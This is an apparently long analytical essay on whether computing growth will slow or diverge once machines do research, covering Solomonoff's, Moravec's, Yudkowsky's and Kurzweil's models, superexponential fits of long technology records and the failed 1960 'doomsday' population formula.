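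Most of the disagreement over whether Moore's law has ended is about which measure in the table to use. Transistors per package have roughly kept doubling every two years, so by that measure one can reasonably say the law still holds. Moore's own measure was the number of components per chip at which the cost per component is lowest, and he tied it to a steep fall in that cost. By that standard, the case that the law has ended is much stronger, especially after 2020.

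### A fixed push against growing resistance

All of these explanations take the pace of effort by engineers and investors as given and attribute the slowdown to growing obstacles, whether leakage, heat, the size of atoms or the price of a plant. This slowdown can be modeled by dA/dt = kA^p with p below 1, or by an S-curve approaching its ceiling.

This form does not easily explain the long steady period before the slowdown. An industry facing new obstacles in every generation would be unlikely to keep growing at a steady exponential rate by luck. According to Brooks, memory makers all knew when customers would expect the next chip, with four times the capacity, and planned to have it ready. They even agreed on when to slow the schedule a little. If Brooks is right, the schedule kept the doubling time constant, and companies adjusted their effort to meet it. Research effort on chips did rise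 enormously over the same decades.

Still, the extra effort came from people who decided to spend more. The standard account doesn't make that effort depend on the chips themselves, even though engineers use computers to design them. Moore raised the possibility of such a link in 1965, when he suggested that automated procedures might one day turn a logic diagram into a finished design "without any special engineering".

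## Why would anyone expect Moore's law to diverge instead?

Chip engineers used ever better computers during the decades of steady doubling, but their brains ran at the same speed. An engineer in 2005 could run simulations that were impossible in 1975, yet took about as long to think of an idea, read a paper or argue in a meeting. Some writers think the doubling time stayed fixed because the speed of thought did. If they are right, the doubling time should shrink once computers do the research themselves, since each doubling of computing speed would also double the speed of the researchers.

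Suppose machines as capable as human engineers take over the research when the doubling time is two years. After two years they run twice as fast, so they do the next two years' worth of research in one year. The doubling after that takes six months, and the next takes three months. The sum 2 + 1 + 1/2 + 1/4 + ... equals 4, so computing speed diverges four years after the machines take over.

### Solomonoff's model

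Ord credits this halving series to Ray Solomonoff, who spent his career on machines that learn general rules from examples. The original model is a little different. Solomonoff (1985), in *The time scale of artificial intelligence*, made the machine researchers more numerous rather than faster, and started from a doubling time of four years. He used two equations:

dc/dt = Rx

d(ln x)/dt = Ac

Here c is the size of the computer science community, counting people and machines, and x is the computing power that a dollar buys. Both start at 1. R is yearly spending on machine researchers, scaled so that R = 1 would buy a machine community as large as the human one in a year at the starting price.

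As computers get cheaper, the same budget buys more researchers (the equation for c), and more researchers raise the percentage rate at which computers improve (the equation for x). Solomonoff set A to 0.1733 so that the human community on its own doubles x every four years. Once there are as many machine researchers as human ones, c is 2 and the doubling time is two years.

Dividing one equation by the other shows that x rises with the square of c. Putting that back into the equation for c gives

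dc/dt = A(c² − 1)/2 + R

For large c this is almost the equation dA/dt = kA^p with p = 2, so c diverges however small the budget is. Solomonoff gave the waiting time as 4.62 years for R = 1, 11.11 years for R = 0.1 and 21.51 years for R = 0.01. An exact solution gives times about a tenth of a year shorter. Cutting the budget a hundredfold makes the wait less than five times as long. When the budget is small, each further tenfold cut adds about 13 years, which is how long ordinary progress takes to make computers ten times cheaper.

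Solomonoff also estimated when the divergence would happen. He guessed that hardware with the power of a human brain cost $10 million in 1985, so 10,000 such machines, enough to match the world's computer scientists, would have cost $100 billion. If prices halve every four years, the cost falls about a thousandfold in 40 years, to $100 million in 2025. Spending $10 million a year from then on corresponds to R = 0.1, and by his equation c diverges 11 years later, in 2036. Most of the growth comes at the end. The community takes more than five years to double, then passes ten times its original size about 14 months before the divergence and 100 times about six weeks before.

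Solomonoff took the infinity as a sign that the equations break down, and expected only that the community would grow at least 100-fold. He worried about the assumption that computing would keep getting exponentially cheaper. Earlier price declines had required radically new technologies, from vacuum tubes to transistors to integrated circuits, and for those still undiscovered, he wrote, "we only have a faith based on performance of the past". The date of 2036 also covers only the hardware. Somebody would first have to work out a general theory of problem solving, which he thought might take one to 50 years.

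He added in an afterthought that his estimate of the hardware cost might be too low by a factor of 3 to 10, but that he had probably overestimated the machine needed to match the community by at least as much. Human scientists share ideas through speech, which is slow, while the parts of one large machine could share everything. He therefore expected a machine *n* times as large to do much more than *n* times as much science.

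### How fast must the machines improve?

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of MIRI, based his argument mainly on speed. In *Staring into the Singularity 1.2.5* (2001), a revision of a 1996 essay, he asked what happens to a two-year doubling time when computers do the research. The blog post *Eliezer S Yudkowsky and Singularity* quotes his answer, which restates the trend as a doubling every two years, then every two years of work, then every two subjective years of work, meaning years as the researchers experience them. These are equivalent while humans do the work. Once machines of human ability do it, the doublings take two calendar years, then one year, then six months, and so on.

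Yudkowsky calculated that this would happen in 2021, using the speed of computers at the time, the doubling time and an estimate of the brain's processing power. Those numbers don't help predict when anyone will know how to write the software, and no singularity occurred in 2021.

The series assumes that machines replace people all at once. Moravec (1999), in *Simple Equations for Vinge's Technological Singularity*, let them take over gradually. (Hans Moravec is a roboticist, and Vernor Vinge is the novelist and mathematician who popularised the term "technological singularity".) Moravec assumed that each new piece of knowledge multiplies computer speed by the same factor, so that speed V equals e^W, where W is the world's knowledge. He chose units that remove all the constants and considered three ways for knowledge to grow:

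- Humans add knowledge at a constant rate, dW/dt = 1. Then V = e^t, which is ordinary Moore's law.
- Computers alone add knowledge, in proportion to their speed, dW/dt = V. Then V = −1/t, a hyperbola that diverges at t = 0.
- Humans and computers both add knowledge, dW/dt = 1 + V. Then V = 1/(e^(−t) − 1), which also diverges at t = 0.

The mixed case is the most realistic, and for a long time it looks just like Moore's law. With a two-year doubling time, V is 0.1% above the pure exponential 20 years before it diverges, 3% above it ten years before, and 33% above it four years before. V is also the ratio of computers' contribution to research to humans' contribution. When the contributions are equal, V is twice the pure exponential and will diverge in exactly one doubling time, or two years. So while machines do only a small part of the research, a record of steady doubling can't rule out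 this kind of divergence.

Growth can diverge even without exponential improvement from one generation to the next. Suppose that every generation of machines takes the same amount of thinking to design, so a generation that runs ten times as fast as the original designs its successor in a tenth of the time. If successive generations run at 1, 2, 3 and 4 times the original speed, the design times add up to 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + 1/4 and so on. That sum has no limit, although it reaches only 14.4 after a million generations, and speed grows exponentially over time. If the generations run at 1, 4, 9 and 16 times the original speed, the design times add up to only 1.64, and speed diverges.

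Moravec tried weaker assumptions than V = e^W, which treats innovations as independent, so that a better sorting algorithm, a better processor layout and a denser circuit multiply each other's effects. He conceded that much new knowledge just makes older knowledge obsolete, and that searching a larger body of knowledge may take more computing. But growth still diverged when he replaced W in the exponent with its square root or its fourth root. It was only exponential with V = W, but diverged again with V = W², which is what happens if computers become both more powerful and more numerous in proportion to knowledge.

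Moravec's *SIMPLER Equations for Vinge's Technological Singularity* (2003) narrowed down the border between growth that diverges and growth that doesn't. The equation dx/dt = x(1 + log x) gives a double exponential, which never diverges, but squaring the bracket makes x infinite at t = 1. Ord restates the result in terms of generations. For growth to diverge, the *n*th generation has to be faster than the original by a factor a little above n log(n) log(log(n)), with further logarithms continuing the pattern. For the tenth generation, n log(n) is only 23, while nine doublings give 512.

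So the machines don't have to improve very fast. The stronger assumption is that each generation takes no more thinking to design than the last. If each took twice as much as the one before, machines that doubled in speed would still need two years per generation, and the growth would be an ordinary exponential.

### Kurzweil's reply

In a 2003 exchange with Vinge and Moravec, which Ord describes, the inventor Ray Kurzweil accepted the feedback but not the infinity. He preferred the equation for double exponential growth:

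dA/dt = kA log(A)

A is the number of researchers, and log(A) is how much each one contributes, which rises slightly with more colleagues to learn from. Kurzweil thought that the long record of computing already showed this kind of growth. He also found it hard to see how "infinite knowledge, or infinite information processing" could come from a finite world.

A finite world is a poor reason to choose Kurzweil's equation over one that diverges, because a double exponential must also fail at some point. The case for his equation depends on the evidence for its logarithm, and small changes to the equation would produce different kinds of growth. If each researcher's contribution rose as log(A) to the power 1.1, growth would diverge. But if extra researchers got in each other's way even slightly, the growth rate would fall as A rose.

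### Which clock does the law follow?

Moore's law gives a doubling time in calendar years. In *Sustained Strong Recursion*, Yudkowsky (2008) pointed out that the history of chips fits another law equally well, in which computing doubles after a fixed amount of thinking and experimenting by researchers. Both laws fit because each calendar year has always contained a year of researchers' experience. He preferred the second law because research causes chips to improve and the passage of calendar time doesn't.

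The consequences differ once researchers run on the chips they design. If y is the research time that has passed for them, and computing speed is e^y, then research time passes at the rate

dy/dt = e^y

The solution is y = −ln(C − t), where C is the divergence date. Speed is then 1/(C − t), the same hyperbola Moravec found for computers working alone.

Engineers already use computers to design chips, but faster computers alone may not help them much. Yudkowsky imagined giving Intel's engineers of 2008 either only computers from 1998 or computers from 2018 without the knowledge behind them. He guessed that the doubling time, which he took to be 18 months, would become 19 months with the older computers and 17 with the newer ones. If the engineers were instead human minds running as software, chips from six doublings ahead would make them work 64 times faster.

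One reader objected to the guess about Intel in the comments, saying that modern chips are so complex that engineers have to simulate them before manufacture, which would be impossible on 1998 hardware. Yudkowsky answered that Intel would link many old computers together and spend more on them, and he asked for evidence from someone in the industry. I don't think the outcome matters much to the argument. The doubling time didn't shrink over the decades, though it should have if better computers were already speeding up research a great deal, unless increasing difficulty cancelled the gain.

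Yudkowsky did not mean the scenario as a forecast. He thought that smarter minds would matter more than faster ones, and he avoided treating more researchers as a substitute for faster ones, since ten thousand people can't do in one year what a hundred can do in a hundred years. Robin Hanson, an economist, objected that the model leaves out things that even the simplest standard growth models include, and that a loop in which each factor encourages the next need not accelerate.

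A third possible clock is the number of chips that manufacturers have ever made. In a steadily growing industry all three clocks agree, but they give different answers if research suddenly becomes ten times faster while everything else stays the same:

| Clock | Computing doubles | With research ten times faster |
|---|---|---|
| Calendar time | Every two years | Every two years, as before |
| Researcher time | After every two years that researchers experience | About every ten weeks |
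| Cumulative production | Each time total output grows by a fixed multiple | Every two years, until factories make chips faster |

People often extrapolate trends over calendar time without saying so. In the second post of the Princeton CITP series, Felten took Moore's law as the best historical analogy for the growth of machine intelligence. Computing power grew 60% a year, roughly ten-billion-fold in total, and human life did not fundamentally change. But human researchers produced that 60%. Assuming the same rate for machines that design machines means assuming that progress should be measured against calendar time, which is the point in dispute.

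Moore's law may depend partly on calendar time. If Brooks is right that memory makers timed each generation to their customers' expectations, part of the regularity came from a schedule. Chip plants also take years to build, however fast their designers think. Yudkowsky's model avoids this limit by assuming that robots and sensors speed up along with the researchers, so that experiments and construction keep pace. If only thinking speeds up, the time needed for physical work limits the rate of progress.

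### When the clock is production

Wright's law, named after the aircraft engineer Theodore Wright, uses the production clock. Every time the total number of units ever made doubles, the cost of a unit falls by the same percentage. Cheaper goods sell in larger numbers, and making more of them lowers the cost further, so this loop can diverge too, even if people don't think any faster.

Let Q be the total number of units ever made. Suppose that cost falls as Q to the power −w, and that yearly sales rise as cost to the power −e, where e measures how strongly buyers respond to price. Sales add to the total, so

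dQ/dt = kQ^(we)

This is the equation dA/dt = kA^p with p = w × e, so output diverges when w × e exceeds 1. The result is only arithmetic and does not establish the real values of w and e for chips.

If each doubling of output cuts cost by 20%, w is 0.32 and the production loop diverges only if e is above 3.1, which means that a 10% price cut must raise sales by almost 40%. If each doubling cuts cost by 30%, e must be above 1.9, and if each doubling halves the cost, e must be above 1. Solomonoff's fixed budget corresponds to e = 1, because buyers who spend the same amount every year buy twice as much at half the price. With that budget, the loop diverges only if each doubling of output more than halves the cost.

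Without measured values of w and e, the best available check is the record of cost per transistor. If w times e had stayed above 1, the fall in cost should have sped up, but it slowed. If Wright's law applies to transistors, the product was probably below 1, or it was above 1 and something else, such as the rising price of chip plants, cancelled the effect.

A product of w and e below 1 can still explain steady growth. Suppose demand for chips also rises by g% a year because the economy grows. Output growth then settles at g/(1 − we) per cent a year. If w times e is 0.9 and g is 3.5, that is 35% a year, close to the pace of Moore's law. A production loop somewhat short of divergence could therefore turn modest economic growth into decades of rapid doubling. On this account, faster research would have little effect unless it also raised demand. It might raise demand if the researchers ran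 on chips, because adding researchers would then mean buying more chips. Moravec's V = W² is the closest case in his equations, because the number of computers grows along with their power.

### Would Moore's law stop first?

Jacob Cannell's *Subjective Relativity Time Dilation and Divergence*, a LessWrong post, started an argument about limits. The "divergence" in its title refers to cultures drifting apart, which Cannell expected among minds that think so fast that messages between them seem to take years. He did not expect hardware to keep pace with such minds, because making new chips depends on slow physical events. Even if nanotechnology cut the transition between chip generations to eight hours, that would be about a million subjective years for a mind running a billion times faster than a brain. In calendar time, a fixed eight hours per generation would produce extremely fast exponential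 growth, but that growth would never diverge.

In the comments, however, Cannell defended unlimited acceleration. He argued that a plot of the growth of complexity over the history of the universe heads for infinity, and he saw no reason why it should stop. A critic replied that trends such as Moore's law would end too soon for his predictions to work. Cannell then explained that he was using "singularity" to mean a region where existing models fail. He suggested that undiscovered physics, or computers that reuse their waste heat, might postpone the limits.

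The critic answered that known physics explains why chips have improved so far, and also implies that the improvement will stop. Adding an unknown effect that keeps it going explains the past no better, so the past trend is no evidence for the effect. I think this is right, and it applies to anyone who cites a long trend as a reason to expect progress beyond a physical limit. The argument doesn't establish how high the limit is or how quickly chips could reach it.

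### What each account predicts

The standard account of the slowdown predicts that doubling times lengthen and doubling eventually stops. The divergence argument predicts that doubling times shrink if research speeds up along with the chips, for as long as there are improvements left to find. The engineers designing chips in 2005 did not think faster as chips improved, so the slowdown in clock speeds around then is not evidence against the argument.

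A slower trend would delay the divergence without necessarily preventing it. In Moravec's mixed case, the divergence comes one doubling time after machines begin to contribute as much as people. At the 4% a year that Thompson found for processors by 2018, that would be about 18 years rather than two. The trend doesn't have to stay exponential either. If computing speed rises as the square of research time, and the researchers run on the computers they improve, their speed still diverges. If computing speed rises only in proportion to research time, it grows exponentially in calendar time, and if it rises more slowly than that, it never diverges.

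Even a long stall would matter less to such researchers. Yudkowsky imagined a decade in which chips don't improve at all, followed by a breakthrough. Researchers running 64 times faster than people would get through that decade in about eight weeks. This assumes their experiments speed up just as much, which is less plausible for building a plant than for checking a design.

A hard ceiling is different, because no amount of research gets past it. Suppose that chips can double in speed only ten more times. Human engineers who need two years for each doubling reach the ceiling in 20 years. Researchers who start at the same pace but speed up with their chips reach it in just under four years, and most of the improvement comes in the last few months. Chips reach the same final speed in both cases, but in the second the doubling time shrinks from two years to about a day and a half.

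## Do long records of computing grow faster than exponentially?

Transistor counts go back only to 1959, and a gradual change in the growth rate can go undetected in a record that short. Long before then, people stored information on punch cards, sent it over telegraph cables and processed it with mechanical calculators. If the growth rate of computing has been rising, a record that includes those technologies is more likely to show it.

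### Six series of records

Koh and Magee assembled long records of computing in 2006. They tracked what each technology does, so that one series could cover several generations of machines. They measured storage as the data held in a given volume, bandwidth as the data a cable carries per second, and computation as the instructions a machine carries out per second, and made a second version of each series that takes cost into account. The storage series run from punch cards through magnetic tape to magnetic and optical disks, and the computation series run from mechanical calculators to supercomputers. Koh and Magee concluded that all six trends were roughly exponential and estimated a constant growth rate for each.

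Nagy, Farmer and colleagues (2011) used the same data in *Superexponential Long-term Trends in Information Technology*. Five of the six series begin in the nineteenth century. The researchers kept only the machines whose performance no earlier machine had matched. The data have many gaps, but gaps affect a list of records less than an average, because a list of records doesn't require finding every ordinary machine.

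Koh and Magee's method unrealistically treated each data point as independent of its neighbours. A good design influences the next few, so several points in a row can lie above the trend for the same reason. A test that counts them as separate evidence will find bends too easily. Nagy and colleagues allowed the errors to be correlated, with the correlation fading as the points get further apart in time.

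### Letting the data choose the bend

They then fitted a family of curves that can bend either way:

y(t) = [1 + λ(α + βt)]^(1/λ)

Here y is performance, α sets its level, β sets the pace, and the shape parameter λ determines the kind of growth. Differentiating gives dy/dt = βy^(1−λ), which is dA/dt = kA^p with p = 1 − λ. So growth is slower than exponential when λ is positive and approaches exponential as λ approaches zero. When λ is negative, the curve diverges in the year −(α + 1/λ)/β.

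The doubling time in this family changes at a constant rate of 0.69λ years per year. If λ is −0.1, it shortens by about 0.07 years every year.

The estimated λ was negative and statistically significant in all six series, so Nagy and colleagues rejected the exponential model for each one. The fitted doubling times all shrink over time.

They also calculated the year in which each curve diverges, but the standard errors were too large for the dates to be informative. The date depends on 1/λ, so when λ is small, a slight change in it shifts the date a lot, just as a slight change in p does when p is close to 1. An estimate of λ can be precise enough to exclude zero and still leave the date uncertain by decades. The date also changes as new data are added. *Modelling Singularities in Macroevolution* repeats an example in which Charlemagne, fitting data up to the year 800, would have expected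 a singularity in 300 years, while Napoleon would have expected one in 30.

The chosen family of curves excludes the double exponential, so if the data bend upwards at all, the fit has to produce a date of divergence. The negative values of λ are good evidence of a bend, but little evidence of whether the right curve reaches infinity.

Nagy and colleagues suggested why technology might follow this family. Suppose an innovation needs many independent steps and arrives when the last one is finished. The date of the last step then nearly always follows one of three statistical patterns. If the costs of independent technologies also add up, one pattern leads to growth slower than exponential, one to exponential growth and one to divergence. Only the diverging pattern has a latest possible date, by which every step must be complete. The argument doesn't explain why growth would diverge, because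 it assumes a final date at the outset.

### Four curves and no winner

To test whether the bend implied a divergence to infinity, the team compared the hyperbola with three other curves. The piecewise exponential joins two exponentials at a break, whose date is also fitted. Each parameter count below includes two parameters that describe the noise around the curve.

| Curve | Parameters | Doubling time after the data end | Result |
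|---|---|---|---|
| Exponential | 4 | Constant | Rejected in all six series |
| Hyperbola | 5 | Falls in a straight line to zero | Fits about as well as the two below |
| Double exponential | 5 | Keeps shrinking but never reaches zero | Scores worse than the hyperbola in four series |
| Piecewise exponential | 6 | Constant | Scores better than the hyperbola in five series |

A curve with more parameters will usually fit better even if it is wrong, so the comparison used a score that charges for them, the Bayesian information criterion (BIC):

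BIC = (number of parameters) × log(number of data points) − 2 × log(likelihood)

The likelihood measures how probable the data would be if the curve were right. A lower score is better, and each extra parameter raises the score, for example by 3.4 with 30 data points. The three accelerating curves differed too little for Nagy and colleagues to rank them with any confidence.

The score could hardly have settled the matter, since it measures only how closely a curve passes the existing points, and the curves nearly coincide there. Their forecasts differ widely. If a technology's doubling time fell from three years in 1900 to one year in 2000, the hyperbola would have a doubling time of 2 years in 1950 and the double exponential 1.7, a difference that the scatter among early machines could easily hide. From 2000 to 2040, an exponential that keeps doubling once a year would go through 40 doublings,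 the double exponential about 50, and the hyperbola about 80. By 2040 the hyperbola would be about a billion times higher than the double exponential, and in 2050 it would become infinite.

These doubling times come from Kurzweil's *The Law of Accelerating Returns Revisited* (2005), where he wrote that computer power doubled every three years early in the twentieth century, every two years in the middle, and every year by the time of writing. Those round numbers happen to decrease linearly over time, as doubling times do in hyperbolic growth. But he fitted a double exponential to the data, with doubling times of 4.1 years in 1900, 2.2 in 1950 and 1.2 in 2000.

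Kurzweil also derived the double exponential from rising spending. In his model, knowledge of how to build computers grows in proportion to computing power multiplied by the resources spent on it. With constant resources, growth is exponential. If resources grow exponentially, so does the growth rate of knowledge. This would explain why doubling times shrank during a century when people did the research at human speed, but the acceleration would last only as long as spending kept growing. Solomonoff and Yudkowsky had a different cause in mind, so even clear faster-than-exponential growth in the historical record wouldn't show that their feedback had begun.

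### A bend or a break?

The good score of the piecewise exponential fits an older finding. Nordhaus (2007), in *Two Centuries of Productivity Growth in Computing*, collected the speed and price of 253 computing devices, from hand calculation onwards, and measured how much standard computation each could do for a given cost. The most likely date for a break in the trend was 1944. Before the war, computing productivity rose by around 3% a year, about as fast as productivity in the rest of the economy. Afterwards progress was many times faster, as his estimates of the fall in cost show when converted into halving times:

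| Period | Cost of computing halved every |
|---|---|
| 1945–55 | 1.5 years |
| 1955–65 | 1.6 years |
| 1965–75 | 1.9 years |
| 1975–85 | 3.2 years |
| 1985–95 | 0.9 years |
| 1995–2006 | 1.1 years |

Doubling times lengthened for forty years after the Second World War and then dropped suddenly, whereas on a hyperbola they would shrink steadily. Nordhaus couldn't explain the slow middle period and left it as an open question. A smooth curve drawn from 1850 to 2006 would still bend upwards, because nearly all the early points are slow and nearly all the late ones are fast.

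The date of the break is somewhat suspect because Nordhaus changed his measure of performance at about the same time. Up to about 1944 he used the time a machine took to add numbers, and for later machines he used broader formulas and tests. He compared his full measure with addition time alone for 1900 to 1978 and found that the two grew at nearly the same rate. The change of measure is therefore unlikely to have created the break, although he warned that the data from before 1945 contain large errors.

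Rougher records can more easily show a false acceleration. In *Accelerating Socio-Technological Evolution*, Heylighen estimated that a letter carried on horseback moved information at 0.03 bits per second, a telegraph at 3, the first computer links of the 1960s at 300, and modern optical cables at billions. He extrapolated hyperbolic growth to a singularity around 2040. But the 300 bits per second was the speed of a single link between computers, at a time when one coaxial cable already carried thousands of telephone calls. Comparing an ordinary line from the 1960s with the best cables of the 2000s exaggerates the recent acceleration.

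A piecewise fit that allows one break can allow more. In *What Next?*, the computer scientist Jim Gray divided the history of performance per price into three periods, with a doubling time of seven years before transistors and 2.3 years between 1955 and 1985. Nagy and colleagues distrusted the piecewise fit, even though it scored well, because if there have been two trends there could be a third, and the fit can't predict when it will start. The investor Steve Jurvetson had warned them that people can tell any story they like by choosing the segments.

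In *Transcending Moore's Law* (2009), Jurvetson argued that neither the Great Depression nor the World Wars made a meaningful difference to the long-term trend. That is hard to reconcile with Nordhaus's data, in which the biggest change occurs around the Second World War.

Jurvetson argues that each technology follows an S-curve, while the long-term trend continues as new technologies replace old ones. This is a popular explanation for long exponential trends. Engineers switch to a new technology as the old one levels off, so a chain of S-curves can look like one exponential, but only if the switches come at regular intervals and each ceiling is higher than the last by a similar factor. For example, the chain grows exponentially if each technology lasts 20 years and raises the ceiling a thousandfold. If each still raises the ceiling a thousandfold but lasts only 80% as long as the one before,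 starting from 20 years, the durations add up to 20/(1 − 0.8) = 100 years, and the chain diverges at that point. A chain of S-curves can therefore grow exponentially or diverge, depending on how often new technologies arrive.

In Nordhaus's study, relay machines begin in 1939, vacuum tube machines in 1942, transistor machines in 1956 and microprocessors in 1971. Nothing has replaced the microprocessor in the 55 years since. Designers have changed it a great deal, for example by building graphics chips that do thousands of calculations in parallel, but those are also made of silicon transistors. If new technologies were ever replacing old ones at a faster and faster rate, they stopped doing so half a century ago.

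### What happened after the data ended

Koh and Magee published their data in 2006, so the 2011 fits use data that end at about the time clock speeds stalled. Later data can test the fits. The predicted dates of divergence are too vague to check, but the hyperbola and the double exponential both predict that doubling times shorten, and the piecewise exponential predicts that they stay constant. Longer doubling times would therefore contradict every curve that remained after the comparison.

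Rieber, in *Exponential and non-exponential trends in information technology*, a post co-written for MIRI, extended Koh and Magee's series of instructions per dollar to about 2013 by adding newer processors. At first the extended series still looked like a straight line on a logarithmic chart, which suggests that growth was exponential but no faster.

A more careful study found a slowdown. Coyle and Hampton (2023), in *Twenty-first century progress in computing*, matched the scores of processors on industry benchmarks to their prices at release. They added graphics chips separately and then mixed the two under different assumptions about how quickly graphics chips spread. Their rates of decline correspond to these halving times:

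| Cost of computing halved every | 2000–05 | 2005–15 | 2015–22 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary processors | 1.5 years | 3.4 years | 21 years |
| Graphics chips | no data | 2.1 years | 3.7 years |
| Mixture, graphics chips spreading slowly | 1.5 years | 3.3 years | 16 years |
| Mixture, graphics chips spreading quickly | 1.5 years | 3.3 years | 3.6 years |

The 21-year figure is an average over four benchmarks, and one of them, on which the cost of computing rose after 2015, raises it a lot. Without that benchmark the figure is about eight years. Coyle and Hampton date the slowdown to the mid-2010s in their summary, but their table shows that the fall in cost had already slowed by about half after 2005. They track typical chips while Nagy and colleagues tracked records, so the two studies aren't strictly comparable. Even so, the halving time lengthens in every row of Coyle and Hampton's table,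 including the one most favourable to graphics chips.

Growth in raw speed slowed as well. The fastest supercomputer on the TOP500 list could do 60 billion calculations per second in June 1993, 10.5 quadrillion in November 2011 and 1.74 quintillion in November 2024. The record doubled about every 13 months from 1993 to 2011 and about every 21 months from 2011 to 2024.

Kurzweil used his double exponential to forecast that $1,000 would buy 10^16 calculations per second, his estimate for the human brain, around 2023. Nvidia's RTX 4090 graphics card, released in late 2022 at $1,599, has a peak speed of about 83 trillion calculations per second at standard precision. That is about 5 × 10^13 per $1,000, or roughly 1/200 of the forecast. The RTX 5090 of early 2025 was faster but cost $1,999, so its speed per dollar was almost the same. Both cards can do several times more calculations per second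 at the lower precision that AI programs often use, which would narrow the gap but not close it.

Storage fell behind too. Rieber found that the price of hard-drive space had dropped exponentially for about 30 years, until floods in Thailand destroyed factories in October 2011. Prices rose and then stayed fairly flat for the next couple of years. The floods were temporary, but the old pace didn't come back. Backblaze, which buys hard drives in bulk to store customers' data, paid about 11 cents per gigabyte in 2009 and about 1.4 cents in 2022, so the price halved about every four years. In the earlier record by Matthew Komorowski, one of Rieber's sources, the price had halved about every 14 months. Computer memory (DRAM) had already slowed before the floods. Its capacity per chip quadrupled every three years for two decades, then doubled every two years from 1998, and doubled only once between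 2006 and 2010.

The speeds of successive Ethernet standards, which govern the links between computers in a network, are a convenient record of bandwidth. The fastest standard rose from 100 megabits per second in 1995 to 10 gigabits in 2002, 100 gigabits in 2010 and 800 gigabits in 2024. The doubling time lengthened from about one year in the first period to 2.4 years in the second and 4.7 years in the third. Ethernet is only a proxy for the long-distance cables in Koh and Magee's data, which can carry many such links side by side.

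The earlier growth could have been hyperbolic even though progress later slowed. Nagy, Farmer and Gonzales (2011) argued in *The singularity as a phase transition* that a fitted date of infinity should be read as a deadline by which the trend has to change. A hyperbolic trend that broke down around 2005 would fit that reading, but so would two exponentials followed by a slowdown. The break can't count as a successful prediction, because nobody could date the deadline in advance.

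## What happened to the law that put infinite population in November 2026?

World population is the best-documented case of a trend projected to diverge on a specific date. In 1960, three researchers at the University of Illinois fitted world population to a curve that becomes infinite on Friday, 13 November 2026. As of October 2026, about 8.3 billion people are alive, and population growth has been slowing for half a century.

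Von Foerster, Mora and Amiot (1960), in *Doomsday*, collected 24 estimates of world population from the time of Christ to 1958 and discarded any that seemed merely to repeat another. Biologists usually expected a population to follow an S-curve, because animals that can't cooperate compete for food, and compete more intensely as their numbers rise. S-curves fit fruit flies in milk bottles quite well. Heinz von Foerster, a physicist, and his colleagues argued that people differ because they can communicate and form coalitions, so a fully connected humanity would act like a single player in a game against nature. If a larger coalition plays better, the growth rate should rise with the number of people.

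They assumed that the growth rate is proportional to some power of the population, N, and let the data choose the power. The best fit was N^1.01, so the feedback exponent p is almost exactly 2, and the curve is the simplest hyperbola:

N = 1.79 × 10¹¹ / (2026.87 − t)^0.99

Here t is the year. The population is roughly 179 billion divided by the number of years left until 2026.87, and each doubling takes half the remaining time. The population estimates typically lay within about 7% of the curve. The .87 falls in mid-November, and since 13 November was von Foerster's birthday, the exact day was probably a joke. The date had a margin of error of plus or minus 5.5 years.

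The team also ran the curve backwards. It gives a plausible 200,000 people a million years ago, but a population of one about 200 billion years ago, long before the universe existed. They were more confident about the future, and claimed that even Charlemagne could have used the formula to date the divergence to within 300 years.

Von Foerster, Mora and Amiot did not expect famine to stop the growth. Technology had kept up with population for a hundred generations, and they trusted it to do so for at least three more, so their descendants would not starve but would be "squeezed to death". They proposed a "peoplo-stat", a mechanism that would hold the population constant by cutting the birth rate by about half, to a little over two children per family.

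### When the formula failed

The table compares the formula with measured population. The measured figures are from the United Nations, except the 1990 figure, which is from the US Census Bureau. Growth rates are averages over the ten years before each date.

| Year | Formula (billions) | Measured (billions) | Formula's growth per year | Measured growth per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1960 | 2.79 | 3.02 | 1.4% | 1.8% |
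| 1970 | 3.28 | 3.69 | 1.6% | 2.0% |
| 1980 | 3.97 | 4.45 | 1.9% | 1.9% |
| 1990 | 5.03 | 5.33 | 2.4% | 1.8% |
| 2000 | 6.88 | 6.1 | 3.1% | 1.4% |
| 2020 | 26.6 | 7.8 | 8.9% | 1.2% |

The formula predicted world population well for thirty years. IBTimes UK's *Another Doomsday?* (2026) notes that in the 1970s and 1980s it was more accurate than many demographers' projections, and that population fell below its predictions from about 1993. By 2020 the formula gave more than three times the actual population, and for October 2026 it gives over a trillion people.

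The formula looks less accurate when judged by growth rates. In the 1950s and 1960s population grew faster than the formula predicted, and by 1970 it was 13% above the predicted total. The actual growth rate matched the formula's in the 1970s and was lower from then on. The predicted total didn't catch up with the actual population until the mid-1990s, so the formula did well for 1990 partly because it had first underestimated growth and then overestimated it. Someone who checked only the population total would have noticed the break about twenty years late.

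The break from the formula appears sooner in the time taken to add each billion people. Under the formula, the fourth billion should have taken 16 years, the fifth 9 and the sixth 6. They took 14, 13 and 12, according to the dates Johansen and Sornette list.

### Why more people meant faster growth

*Modelling Singularities in Macroevolution* derives the same hyperbola that von Foerster got from coalitions, but by assuming that births are proportional to the number of possible pairs of people. This is an odd assumption in demography, since people don't have more children because there are more potential partners on another continent. Since both mechanisms fit equally well, we can't tell from the fit which one is right, or what might make the growth stop.

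Kremer (1993), in *Population Growth and Technological Change*, offered a better mechanism, in which the feedback runs through ideas:

1. Each person has some small chance of inventing something useful. An invention costs the same to make however many people use it, so if twice as many people are alive, technology improves at twice the percentage rate.
2. Land is limited, so at any given level of technology, more people means less output for each. Population rises until income is just high enough to keep it steady, as Malthus had argued.
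3. Better technology raises the number of people that the land can support. If land accounts for a third of output, a 1% improvement in technology supports about 3% more people.

Together these make the growth rate of population proportional to population, which is the equation with p = 2. In Kremer's data, population was about five times as large in 1960 as in 1700, and its growth rate was about six times as high. The match is much worse from one century to the next. Growth was zero or negative in the thirteenth and fourteenth centuries, with the Mongol invasions and the Black Death.

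An obvious objection is that populous countries aren't especially inventive or rich. Kremer's answer was that ideas cross borders. Belgium has fewer people than Zaire (now the Democratic Republic of the Congo) but can use inventions from everywhere. A fair test therefore has to compare societies that could not learn from each other. Rising seas created such societies at the end of the last ice age, when they separated the Old World, the Americas, Australia, Tasmania and the small Flinders Island. By 1500, the Old World, which had begun with the most people, had the most advanced technology and the densest population, followed by the Americas, Australia and Tasmania. The people of Flinders Island had died out. There are only five cases, and the Old World also had more plants and animals worth domesticating, but the test doesn't depend on fitting a curve.

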